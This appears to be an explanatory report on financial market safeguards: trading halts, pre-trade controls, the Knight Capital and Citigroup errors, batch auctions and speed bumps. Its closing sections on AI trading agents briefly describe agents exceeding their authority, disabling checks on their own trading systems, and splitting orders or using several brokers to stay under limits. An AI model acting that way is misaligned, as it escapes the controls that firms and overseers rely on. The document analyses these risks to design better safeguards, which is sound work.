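On three of the four days, the market closed lower than when the halt began. Unlike in 2010, there was serious economic news, which a 15-minute halt couldn't change. A halt can still help in such a crash if it allows orderly trading at lower prices.

A working group set up by the exchanges studied the four days and concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. The exchanges were assessing their own rule, and the four halts came within ten days, during the same crisis, so they are not independent tests. But trading resumed each time without a second halt, a better outcome than China's.

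### The magnet effect in theory

Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) gives the classic argument that the prospect of a halt can make one more likely. Suppose an investor plans to sell half of a holding at 11 a.m. and half at noon, because two smaller sales will lower the price less. If a halt seems likely before noon, the investor may sell everything at 11. When many investors do this, their sales push the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Subrahmanyam also showed that when two markets are linked, a halt in the main one can send orders and price swings to the other.

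Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, investors who are optimistic about a share borrow money to buy more of it, while others are pessimistic. Nobody can sell during a halt, so holding shares bought with borrowed money becomes too risky. The optimists must repay their loans before the halt begins, so they sell shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a low price.

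Investors anticipate this, so the prospect of a halt lowers the price and makes it more volatile well before it reaches the threshold. This volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. The effect is strongest when the pessimists own little of the market, because the price in normal trading then mostly reflects the optimists' views and has further to fall when the pessimists set it.

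Halts can still be useful even if both models are right. Both assume that investors understand the rule and the value of the share, so they leave out mistaken orders, faulty programs and panic about false news, which are the cases where a halt can help most.

### Do traders really rush to sell?

The effect of a halt threshold on prices is hard to measure because a price near the threshold is already moving fast. If it accelerates, traders may be rushing to trade before the halt or reacting to the news that first moved the price. Researchers therefore try to estimate how the price would have moved without the threshold.

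The clearest evidence for a magnet effect comes from markets where a price limit can block trades beyond a set price for the rest of the day. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) used five-minute prices from the Taiwan Stock Exchange in 1998 and 1999, when shares could rise or fall by no more than 7% a day. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence that they accelerated towards the lower limit was weak. Fear of being unable to sell therefore did not explain most of the effect.

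Studies of European venues are more favourable to halts. On the Spanish Stock Exchange, a share that reaches its price limit goes into an auction lasting a few minutes. Abad and Pascual, in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), found no sign that traders hurried to sell or buy before these auctions. The difference from Taiwan makes sense, because a trader who fails to trade before the auction waits only a few minutes.

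*Market Impacts of Circuit Breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the European Union's markets regulator, examined trading halts on EU venues in 2016. Prices swung less after a halt than before it, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, which makes trading more expensive. Price swings tend to fade after an extreme movement even without a halt, so the halts may have caused only part of the reduction.

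In *Single Stock Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014), Brugler and Linton studied trading halts in the shares of the 100 largest companies during July and August 2011, a turbulent period. The halts varied slightly in length for reasons unrelated to the market, so the researchers could compare longer halts with shorter ones. They found little benefit for the halted share, but the halts appeared to reduce the spread of poor trading conditions to other shares. The second result matters most for cascades, although it comes from two months in one market.

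Older comparisons between countries are much weaker evidence. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and also had some of the largest losses. The losses may have had other causes, and countries that expect violent price movements may be more likely to adopt strict rules.

Together, the tests suggest that the magnet effect depends heavily on how long traders expect to be locked out. But the tests covered only people and conventional trading programs. An AI agent could read the rulebook, calculate how far away the threshold is and sell early. Agents using the same model might all sell at the same price, which would strengthen the effect, or they might disagree, as the copies of one model did in the simulated fund run.

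### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges that have no common circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025, prices fell steeply after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of customers' bets in about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. It was the largest such total on record.

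These bets used borrowed money. With $1,000 of their own, a customer might hold a position worth $10,000. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the customer's money, so the exchange's software closes the position before the price falls that far. The forced sale lowers the price, which can trigger another customer's forced sale. This cascade can continue without anyone deciding to sell.

Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller coins lost far more. Prices also diverged between exchanges. USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software used the exchange's own low prices to value the USDe that customers had pledged as collateral for their bets, which caused further forced sales.

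The episode shows how quickly automatic rules can trigger one another when nothing halts them all at once. It does not show that a common halt would have reduced the losses. Bitcoin regained much of its fall within three days without one, so a halt would have seemed to work even if it had no effect. The tariff announcement was also real news that justified some fall. A halt would have trapped customers who had traded with borrowed money, and in the model of Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, that situation causes early selling. The software involved followed fixed rules, so the episode reveals little about how AI agents would have behaved.

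### Designing a better halt

A threshold close to current prices catches errors early but interrupts ordinary trading, while one far from them may halt the market only after the damage is done. China's experience suggests leaving a wide gap between successive thresholds, so that traders don't respond to the first halt by rushing to sell before the second.

*Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a halt that begins when too few orders are waiting in the market, rather than when the price moves too far. Such a rule could have given an earlier warning on 6 May 2010, because standing orders to buy the E-mini had fallen 55% from their early-morning level by 2:30 p.m., before the sale began. But a halt at that point would have stopped a market that was still working, and the rule might cause many false alarms on other days. Traders could also withdraw orders deliberately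 to cause a halt.

A price band is another alternative to a complete halt. In a market simulated in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), bands and halts limited a fall about equally well when they allowed the same price range over the same time. A band may therefore be the better response to a mistaken order, because it lets other trades continue.

How long a halt should last depends on who has to act. Five seconds may be enough for programs to replace their orders. If a person has to find out why an AI agent is selling, five or fifteen minutes is more realistic. Longer halts give people more time, but they also give traders more reason to sell before trading stops. And when only one firm's program is faulty, a longer halt keeps everyone else from trading too, which controls on that firm's orders would avoid.

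If trading resumes after a halt with the first order to arrive, a single large sale can restart the fall. An opening auction collects buy and sell orders before setting a price, and the exchange can extend it if sellers greatly outnumber buyers. The overnight sessions on US exchanges will begin without an opening auction, according to Mondaq's *NYSE And Nasdaq Move To 23-Hour Trading Day* (2026). Because there are also few orders at that hour, the first prices of the night may be unreliable.

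In 2010, the NYSE slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges continued, and orders moved to those exchanges. In the US, a pause in trading a single share now applies on every exchange. Cboe (2026), which runs several exchanges, told the SEC that it was working with others on common criteria for halting and resuming trading.

There is good evidence that trading venues do not always need to coordinate halts. Clapham, Gomber and Panz studied 2,337 halts on Germany's main exchange during which other venues stayed open (*Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, 2017). Trading on those venues fell, and price swings did not spread to them. High-frequency traders seem to have stopped trading there because they relied on the main exchange for prices.

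That result depends on traders choosing to wait. An agent with instructions to sell immediately might use whichever venue is open, as happened when orders were rerouted in 2010. It could also sell a related product, such as a future on the same shares or a fund that holds them. Halting a share on every exchange would not prevent this, but halting only some of the linked products can make the others harder to price, as it did in August 2015.

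## What stops one firm's runaway trading program?

When one firm's program goes wrong, brokers and exchanges can often stop it without halting the whole market. Pre-trade controls automatically reject an order before it reaches the market if its size, price or cost breaks a limit. If bad orders get through, a kill switch can stop the firm from trading.

### One order's path to the exchange

Suppose an investment fund's program is meant to buy $50,000 worth of a share that costs $50, which is 1,000 shares. It mistakenly uses the dollar amount as the number of shares and orders 50,000 shares, worth $2.5 million. The fund is not a member of the exchange, so the order goes through a broker. The limits below are invented, but the checks are standard.

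| Check | Who runs it | Example limit | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum size and value | Broker | $2 million per order | An order for 50,000 shares instead of 1,000 |
| Price collar | Broker | 5% from the current price | A bid of $500 a share instead of $50 |
| Credit limit | Broker | $10 million in total for the fund | Small orders that add up to too much |
| Duplicate check | Broker | Five identical orders a second | A program that keeps repeating an order |
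| Message limit | Broker | 100 messages a second | A program that floods the system |
| Venue limits | Exchange | Its own price, size and message limits | Orders that the broker should have caught |

The first check rejects the $2.5 million order. Suppose instead that the program orders the correct 1,000 shares but doesn't register the purchase, so it orders them again, four times a second. Each order passes the broker's other checks, but the credit limit stops the program after 200 orders, or 50 seconds. This works only if the broker counts waiting orders as well as completed trades. Otherwise the program could send far more than $10 million in orders before the first trades appeared in the total.

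The credit limit works much like a spending cap on a shopping agent, and the message limit resembles the limits websites place on requests. Many firms also run these checks on their own orders, but a check inside the trading program can fail along with the program. In the second example, a limit that relied on the program's own count of its purchases would never take effect, but the broker keeps a separate count.

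Trading firms, brokers and exchanges can each have a kill switch, but it covers only the orders that pass through their own systems and cannot undo completed trades. A broker sees the orders it sends to every exchange, but not those that a trading firm places through another broker. Orders from every broker are visible to an exchange only if they are sent to that exchange.

### The rules in the United States and Europe

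The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) summarises the main requirements. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with the wrong price or size, and duplicate orders. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over the checks, so a customer cannot loosen them.

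The European Union has separate technical standards for trading firms (RTS 6) and trading venues (RTS 7). RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send, and to have a kill switch. RTS 7 requires venues to run their own price and size checks, to limit how many orders each member can send per second, and to be able to cancel a member's orders. The UK kept its own versions of both after leaving the EU.

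In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, issued non-binding guidance on these rules, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Under the guidance, a firm that buys its algorithm from another company remains fully responsible for it and should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The rules still apply if a person approves each order, as long as software chose the price, size or timing. Firms should also consider retesting an algorithm after retraining any part that uses machine learning. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments, according to the law firm Macfarlanes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*.

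Regulators have also proposed changes to the rules for venues. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) consulted on moving its version of RTS 7 into its handbook, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. ESMA has drafted a separate standard on circuit breakers, RTS 7a, which a European Commission document cites.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

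Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10% of trading in the country's listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code in the router to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on.

A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the setting still turned on Power Peg. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted those shares to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, so it now kept sending orders after reaching that number.

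At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, the eighth server sent orders continuously. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which turned on Power Peg there too.

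Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in others. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

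Knight checked orders entering the router, where the 212 customer orders looked normal. It had no adequate check on orders leaving the router, such as comparing them with the orders that had entered. A maximum order size would probably not have helped, because the average trade was about 100 shares.

An enforced limit on the account's total position could have stopped the program almost at once. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block new orders. At the morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

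The market access rule had been in force for about a year, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its controls could stop other erroneous orders. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges in the first case brought under the rule.

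### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had more checks than Knight, and those checks stopped most of a far larger mistake. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares in the proportions of an index, but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

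A data feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price of each unit. The box the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right, although other boxes showed the true value.

The order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings of both kinds but showed only 18 at a time. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. One of them applied to the basket's total value, but its warning gave no figure because of the missing data. A second window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

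| Stage | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading algorithm was set to spread its sales over the day, which limited the damage. The trader noticed and cancelled the rest about 14 minutes after placing the order, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA says the fall coincided with the sales but doesn't estimate how much of it they caused. Citigroup lost $48 million.

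The staff who monitored trading did not stop the sales either. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, a third team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

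The main control missing from Citigroup's London desk was a hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had used one since 2013, and its limit was $4 billion by the time of the accident. London adopted the same limit 11 days after the accident. That limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it is about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so a mistaken basket of $3 billion could still pass. Citigroup also cut the hard limit for each stock in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, which would catch some smaller errors.

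Limits can also become too loose over time. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, then did not review it until after the accident.

### How much harm do the checks prevent?

Regulators publish detailed accounts of controls that failed, but firms rarely publicise the mistaken orders that their controls caught. Enforcement records are therefore good evidence of how controls fail, but they don't reliably show how many accidents controls prevent. Even the $255 billion of sell orders that Citigroup blocked before trading began doesn't measure the benefit, because buyers could not have absorbed sales on that scale and falling prices would probably have alerted someone long before the program finished.

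The US rule is not a good natural experiment, because it took effect for all the brokers it covers at about the same time. Reviews of firms show only how well they comply. A 2024 review by ESMA and national regulators found that most firms used pre-trade controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* reports that the FCA found significant variation among firms that trade with their own money. In the US, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, found that some brokers had set unreasonable credit and capital limits (FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*).

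The main argument for hard limits is that they reject every order that is too large. It is uncertain how often such orders would otherwise reach the market and how much damage they would do.

Each check also takes time. Suppliers of specialised hardware advertise checks that take about a microsecond or less, but independent public measurements are scarce. A microsecond can matter to a high-frequency trader, but not to an AI agent whose language model takes seconds to respond.

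A limit can also cause harm by rejecting a legitimate order. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff saw only that the purchase had been rejected, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. A kill switch could cause a similar loss if it cancelled only one side of a paired trade.

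### What carries over to AI agents

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or pursue a badly designed goal in ways that harm investors or markets. Their reasoning can also be hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, record and restrict their actions, and decide where a person should oversee them. These suggestions are not new requirements, but existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

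FINRA found that brokers were mostly using generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. Some firms have since begun looking at agents that devise trading strategies and place orders, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

Hard limits should work as well on these agents as on older programs, because a broker can reject an order without understanding the reasoning behind it. Human approval is a weaker safeguard. The Citigroup trader approved $196 billion of orders with one click, and someone who approves an agent's orders all day may become just as careless. Soft blocks would offer little protection if the agent had permission to override them.

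The agent also must not be able to change its own limits. An agent that can install software on a firm's trading system might disable a check that runs there, deliberately or by mistake. It could not disable a check on the broker's or exchange's computers unless it also had access to them.

An agent may respond to a rejected order by splitting it into smaller ones. Citigroup's staff did this in 2018 for a legitimate reason, and the firm later changed its software to keep orders within exchanges' limits automatically. An exchange therefore cannot assume that a split order is a fault or an attempt to avoid the rules. If all the orders go through one broker, its credit limit still applies to the total. But an agent with a $10 million limit at each of five brokers could trade $50 million without exceeding any of those limits.

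The checks are least useful when many agents make the same mistake separately. Suppose 2,000 agents, spread evenly across 40 brokers, each sell $100,000 of the same share after reading a false news story. Together they sell $200 million, but each broker sees only 50 orders worth $5 million in all. Every order has a reasonable price and size, and every customer can afford it. The rush of AI agents into one cryptocurrency token was similar, since no single agent had to place an unusual order.

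A kill switch would not help much either, because it would have to cut off thousands of customers whose programs were following their instructions. Price bands and circuit breakers can respond to the combined effect of the orders, but only after the price has moved.

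## Does slowing trading down make markets safer?

Slowing trading by a fraction of a second can make it cheaper for ordinary investors, but there is little evidence that such short delays prevent cascades. Trading venues mainly use either speed bumps, which are short deliberate delays on incoming orders, or batch auctions, which collect orders over an interval and execute them together at one price. Supporters of both mostly want to end a costly contest among trading firms to be a few millionths of a second faster than their rivals. Stopping a crash is a separate aim that probably needs much longer delays.

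### Why a few microseconds are worth money

Most exchanges trade continuously, processing orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at $49.99 and to sell 1,000 at $50.01. The price of a share-index future then jumps, and anyone following it can work out that the share is now worth about $50.06. The offer to sell at $50.01 is out of date, or "stale". The market maker sends a message to cancel it, while three fast trading firms send orders to buy. The table shows when each message arrives, in microseconds (millionths of a second) after the jump.

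| Arrival | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Firm A: buy 1,000 at $50.01 | Buys 1,000 shares |
| 107 | Market maker: cancel the offer | Too late |
| 109 | Firm B: buy 1,000 at $50.01 | Nothing left to buy |
| 112 | Firm C: buy 1,000 at $50.01 | Nothing left to buy |

Firm A gains five cents a share, or $50, and the market maker loses the same amount. Firm A's only advantage was a lead of seven microseconds; it had no private information. Traders call this sniping or latency arbitrage.

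Buying faster equipment doesn't solve the market maker's problem, because rivals can buy it too. If all four firms are equally fast, each firm's message is equally likely to be handled first by the exchange, so the market maker loses three times out of four, for an expected loss of $37.50 per jump. If the market maker trades 25,000 shares with ordinary investors between jumps, it has to charge them an extra 0.15 cents a share to break even.

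### The same orders in a batch auction

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed replacing continuous trading with batch auctions held at intervals such as a tenth of a second. In the example, all four messages would normally arrive before the next auction. The market maker's cancellation would remove the stale offer, and the three orders to buy at $50.01 would go unfilled. Firm A's lead would help only if the auction closed in the seven microseconds between the arrival of its order and that of the cancellation. With auctions every 100,000 microseconds, that would happen in about one jump in 14,000.

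A slow market maker would benefit too. Suppose the cancellation takes half a second, so the stale offer is still there when the auction closes. The three firms can't win by being first, so they have to outbid each other. If A bids $50.03, B bids $50.05 and C bids $50.06, a price between $50.05 and $50.06 matches the 1,000 shares for sale with 1,000 wanted. If the auction uses the midpoint, C buys the shares at $50.055 each and the market maker loses $5 instead of $50.

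### Speed races in London

Ordinary market data show which firm's order succeeded, but not which orders and cancellations arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, including failed orders and cancellations. The data cover 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

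Each of the 100 largest companies' shares had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth lost money within a second.

The winners' profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors' total cost of trading, measured by the effective spread, was just over 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues therefore estimated that a design without races would cut this cost by 17%. They estimated that profits from races total about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

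The message data are strong evidence that the races happen. The 17% saving is less certain, because it leaves out any new costs a different design might create for market makers. Budish also co-wrote both the proposal and the estimate.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange made the opposite change on 23 March 2020, moving all its shares from batch auctions, held about every five seconds, to continuous trading. It had been the only one of the world's 20 largest exchanges that relied on batch auctions. Because all the shares moved at once, none remained in batch auctions for comparison. The switch also came in the middle of the pandemic sell-off, which had wiped out $340 billion of market value in two weeks, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

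Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, matched 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar companies in South Korea, where the pandemic had followed a similar course. They compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, to avoid the worst of the sell-off. Price impact, a measure of how much market makers lose when prices move against them after a trade, rose by 36.4%, as the argument for batch auctions predicts.

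But investors' cost of trading rose by only 5.1%, because the part of market makers' charges that covers their other costs and profits fell by 10.9%. In the third of companies that traded least, the two effects cancelled out. So the London estimate of a 17% saving may be too high if batch auctions raise market makers' other costs.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same event. The firm is a market maker and has an interest in the question.

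| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100 matched Korean companies | Hong Kong's market |
| Period | Three months before and three after, leaving out February to April 2020 | One year before and one year after |
| Cost of trading | Up 5.1% | Down |
| Orders waiting to trade | Down 3.4% at the best price (weak evidence) | More than doubled across the best five prices |
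| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down 18% |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

The two studies often measured different things under the same name. Indriawan and colleagues estimated the cost of trading from the best unfilled orders left after each auction. Citadel Securities used price movements over two minutes as a substitute, but these also depend on how much news there is. Citadel Securities used the same two-minute movements to measure volatility, while Indriawan and colleagues used the gap between each day's highest and lowest prices. The results for waiting orders are compatible, because there could be fewer orders at the best price and more at worse ones.

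Citadel Securities also adjusted for the pandemic by subtracting Hong Kong's percentage change from Taiwan's. Volume rose 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, so it reported a difference of 15 percentage points. Dividing instead (1.95 / 1.80 is about 1.08) shows that Taiwan's volume rose by only 8% relative to Hong Kong's, which is not far from the other study's figure. The same correction reduces the fall in volatility from 18% to 16%.

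The comparison with Korea is more convincing because it matches individual companies and gives similar results for several periods. But the switch also introduced new order types, so neither study isolates the effect of timing. Five-second auctions may also work differently from auctions held fifty times as often. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that Taiwan's market improved overall when the exchange shortened the interval between auctions in steps from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014.

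### Speed bumps in the United States and Canada

IEX, a US exchange, delays incoming orders and outgoing information by 350 microseconds. The delay protects orders whose prices IEX's own computers adjust. These computers receive prices from other exchanges without the added delay, so they can update an order before a fast firm can trade against it. The delay would not directly help the market maker in the example, because IEX would delay the market maker's cancellation by the same amount as firm A's order.

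IEX became a full exchange in August and September 2016, moving shares over in stages. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, by SEC economist Hu (2018), used the staggered dates to study the effects of the change. Hu found no sign that it had harmed the wider market, and some signs that trading had improved. But IEX had already used its speed bump for years as a private trading venue. Becoming an exchange changed its legal status, which made other venues and brokers take its prices into account. The study therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a slightly slower exchange can operate among fast ones than to the claim that the delay itself improves trading.

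In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced an asymmetric delay. Orders that could trade immediately waited one to three milliseconds (thousandths of a second), while market makers could post and cancel large enough offers without waiting. In the example, firm A's order would wait at least 1,000 microseconds, so the cancellation would take effect first.

The same delay can hurt an ordinary investor. Suppose a pension fund tries to buy shares on several exchanges at once. Its orders trade on the other exchanges first, and market makers on Alpha see those trades and cancel their offers before the fund's order gets through.

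Studies disagree about how much Alpha's delay mattered. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that market makers on Alpha gained while trading became more expensive across Canada. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of Canada paper, found no effect on trading costs in the market as a whole. Alpha applied the delay to all its shares at once, and it changed its fees at the same time, which attracted different customers. Each study therefore had to make its own estimate of what would have happened without the delay, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

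### Can slower trading stop a cascade?

A delay of microseconds gives nobody time to intervene. In the earlier example, where a cascade takes about 45 rounds to die down, IEX's delay would add about 16 milliseconds in total, much less than a person's reaction time. Auctions every tenth of a second would add at most 4.5 seconds.

Neither would have made much difference in the Flash Crash, because the selling program reacted to trading volume over a whole minute, and the main fall lasted four and a half minutes, long enough for 2,700 auctions.

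Batch auctions also don't stop agents from all selling at once. Suppose 100 agents read the same false news story and each tries to sell 1,000 shares at any price. Buyers have bid for 40,000 shares at $50, 30,000 at $49 and 30,000 at $48. In continuous trading, the first 40 agents get $50, the next 30 get $49 and the last 30 get $48. In a batch auction, all the agents get $48, because that is the highest price at which buyers will take all 100,000 shares. The price falls to $48 either way, but the sellers receive less on average in the batch auction.

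The auction removes the reason to sell before the other agents in the same batch, which might calm some traders. But an agent that expects the price to fall again still has a reason to sell in this auction rather than the next one. The auction improves the price only if new buyers arrive before it closes. If they bid for another 50,000 shares at $49, all the agents sell at $49.

In comments to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues argued that batch auctions would make small flash crashes less likely because more orders would be waiting to trade. Jagannathan (2019), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, tested a similar idea with the orders for one large Indian company's shares from April to June 2006. On 19 and 22 May, the price fell by more than 3% and recovered by more than 3% within 15 minutes. Jagannathan used the real orders to calculate what would have happened if the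 exchange had collected them into auctions.

With auctions every second, the interval Budish and colleagues had suggested in their 2013 draft, prices and volumes were almost the same as in continuous trading, but auctions every minute made a clear difference.

| | 19 May | 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| Day's highest price above its lowest, continuous trading | 17% | 30% |
| Day's highest price above its lowest, one-minute auctions | 13% | 14% |
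| Price change over the day, continuous trading | −15.2% | −4.3% |
| Price change over the day, one-minute auctions | −15.8% | −4.3% |

The one-minute auctions roughly halved the price swing on 22 May but did not reduce the overall fall on either day. They seem to have helped with a temporary shortage of buyers, but not with sustained selling. They also cut trading volume by nearly a fifth, and small traders' losses on the two days grew by about two thirds.

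This is useful evidence about the mechanics, but it comes from one share and two crashes. It also rests on the assumption that traders would have sent the same orders at the same times. Jagannathan expects some traders to change their behaviour, especially those who buy and sell many times a day.

He also suggests that the interval could depend on market conditions, such as the number of waiting orders. An exchange could then hold auctions every tenth of a second on a calm day and every minute when buyers are scarce. In a crisis this would work much like a series of short trading halts, and traders might rush to sell before the interval lengthened.

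### What slower trading costs

An auction market produces no new prices between auctions, so prices could take longer to reflect news, but this effect seems to have been small in Taiwan. Only one of the four measures of price efficiency that Indriawan and colleagues checked improved clearly after the switch to continuous trading. The effect might be larger with one-minute auctions, and Jagannathan's calculations do not cover it.

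Slower trading can also make it riskier to trade in two markets at once. A market maker that sells shares in a fund often buys a related future immediately to protect itself if prices rise. In an auction, it doesn't know whether it has sold any shares until the auction closes, so it must either buy a future it may not need or wait and risk a higher price. Citadel Securities argues that this uncertainty makes it harder for firms to correct price differences between markets. Market makers' other costs fell after Taiwan's switch, which fits that argument, but lower equipment costs per share or more competition could also explain the fall.

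Traders who dislike waiting may also go elsewhere. Taiwan's exchange had few rivals, but Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues where US investors can trade the same share. Exchanges have little reason to slow trading alone, because they earn fees on trading volume, which rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading. When Cboe received permission in 2021 to hold batch auctions on one of its smaller US exchanges, it planned to keep continuous trading there as well.

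Many European auction venues limit their prices to the range quoted in continuous markets, as Jagannathan notes, so they depend on those markets. A crash that began in the continuous markets would move auction prices too, so a rule meant to slow a cascade would have to cover both.

### Should AI agents have to wait before they trade?

A regulator could require a delay between an AI agent's decision to trade and its order reaching the market, but there appears to be no published trial of such a rule. Existing speed bumps would make almost no difference to an agent whose language model takes two seconds to respond. Such an agent is already too slow to compete with traders who act within microseconds, and IEX's delay would add less than one five-thousandth to its response time.

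An AI agent is more likely to be a victim of these races, because its offers will stay in the market for seconds after they become stale. In London, firms outside the top six provided 58% of the shares bought or sold in races but took only about 20%. Frequent batch auctions could help AI agents that post offers, since fast firms would have to outbid each other for a stale offer.

To reduce the risk of a cascade, the delay would have to be long enough for a useful check. Thirty seconds might be enough for an automated check, but a person would probably need minutes. Even a short wait exposes the agent's principal to price movements, which could help or hurt them. If a share's annual volatility is 20%, its price typically moves by about 4.5 basis points in 30 seconds, which is more than the total trading cost that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London. In a crisis with four times the volatility,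 the typical movement would be about 18 basis points, so the risk would be greatest when markets were most stressed.

A fixed delay also would not spread out orders from agents that act at the same time. If 2,000 agents decide to sell in the same second and each waits 30 seconds, their orders still arrive together. Random waits of up to ten minutes would spread the orders out to about three a second and give buyers more time to respond. But agents still waiting would see the price fall, and some might decide to sell more. Spreading orders over a few minutes would also do little about a slower rush, such as the hour-long rush into a single cryptocurrency token.

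Such a rule would also be hard to enforce, because an order does not show how the sender decided on it. A firm could have a language model write or adjust a conventional trading program, which would then trade in microseconds without using the model again. A rule that covered only orders sent directly by a language model would miss these programs and delay only agents that are already slow.

The wait would be more useful if someone used it to check the orders. In the earlier example of agents selling $200 million of one company's shares through 40 brokers, an exchange that held the orders for 30 seconds could add them up before the price moved. It could then combine them in an auction and invite buyers. But announcing the sales would let fast traders sell first, and keeping them secret would attract fewer buyers.

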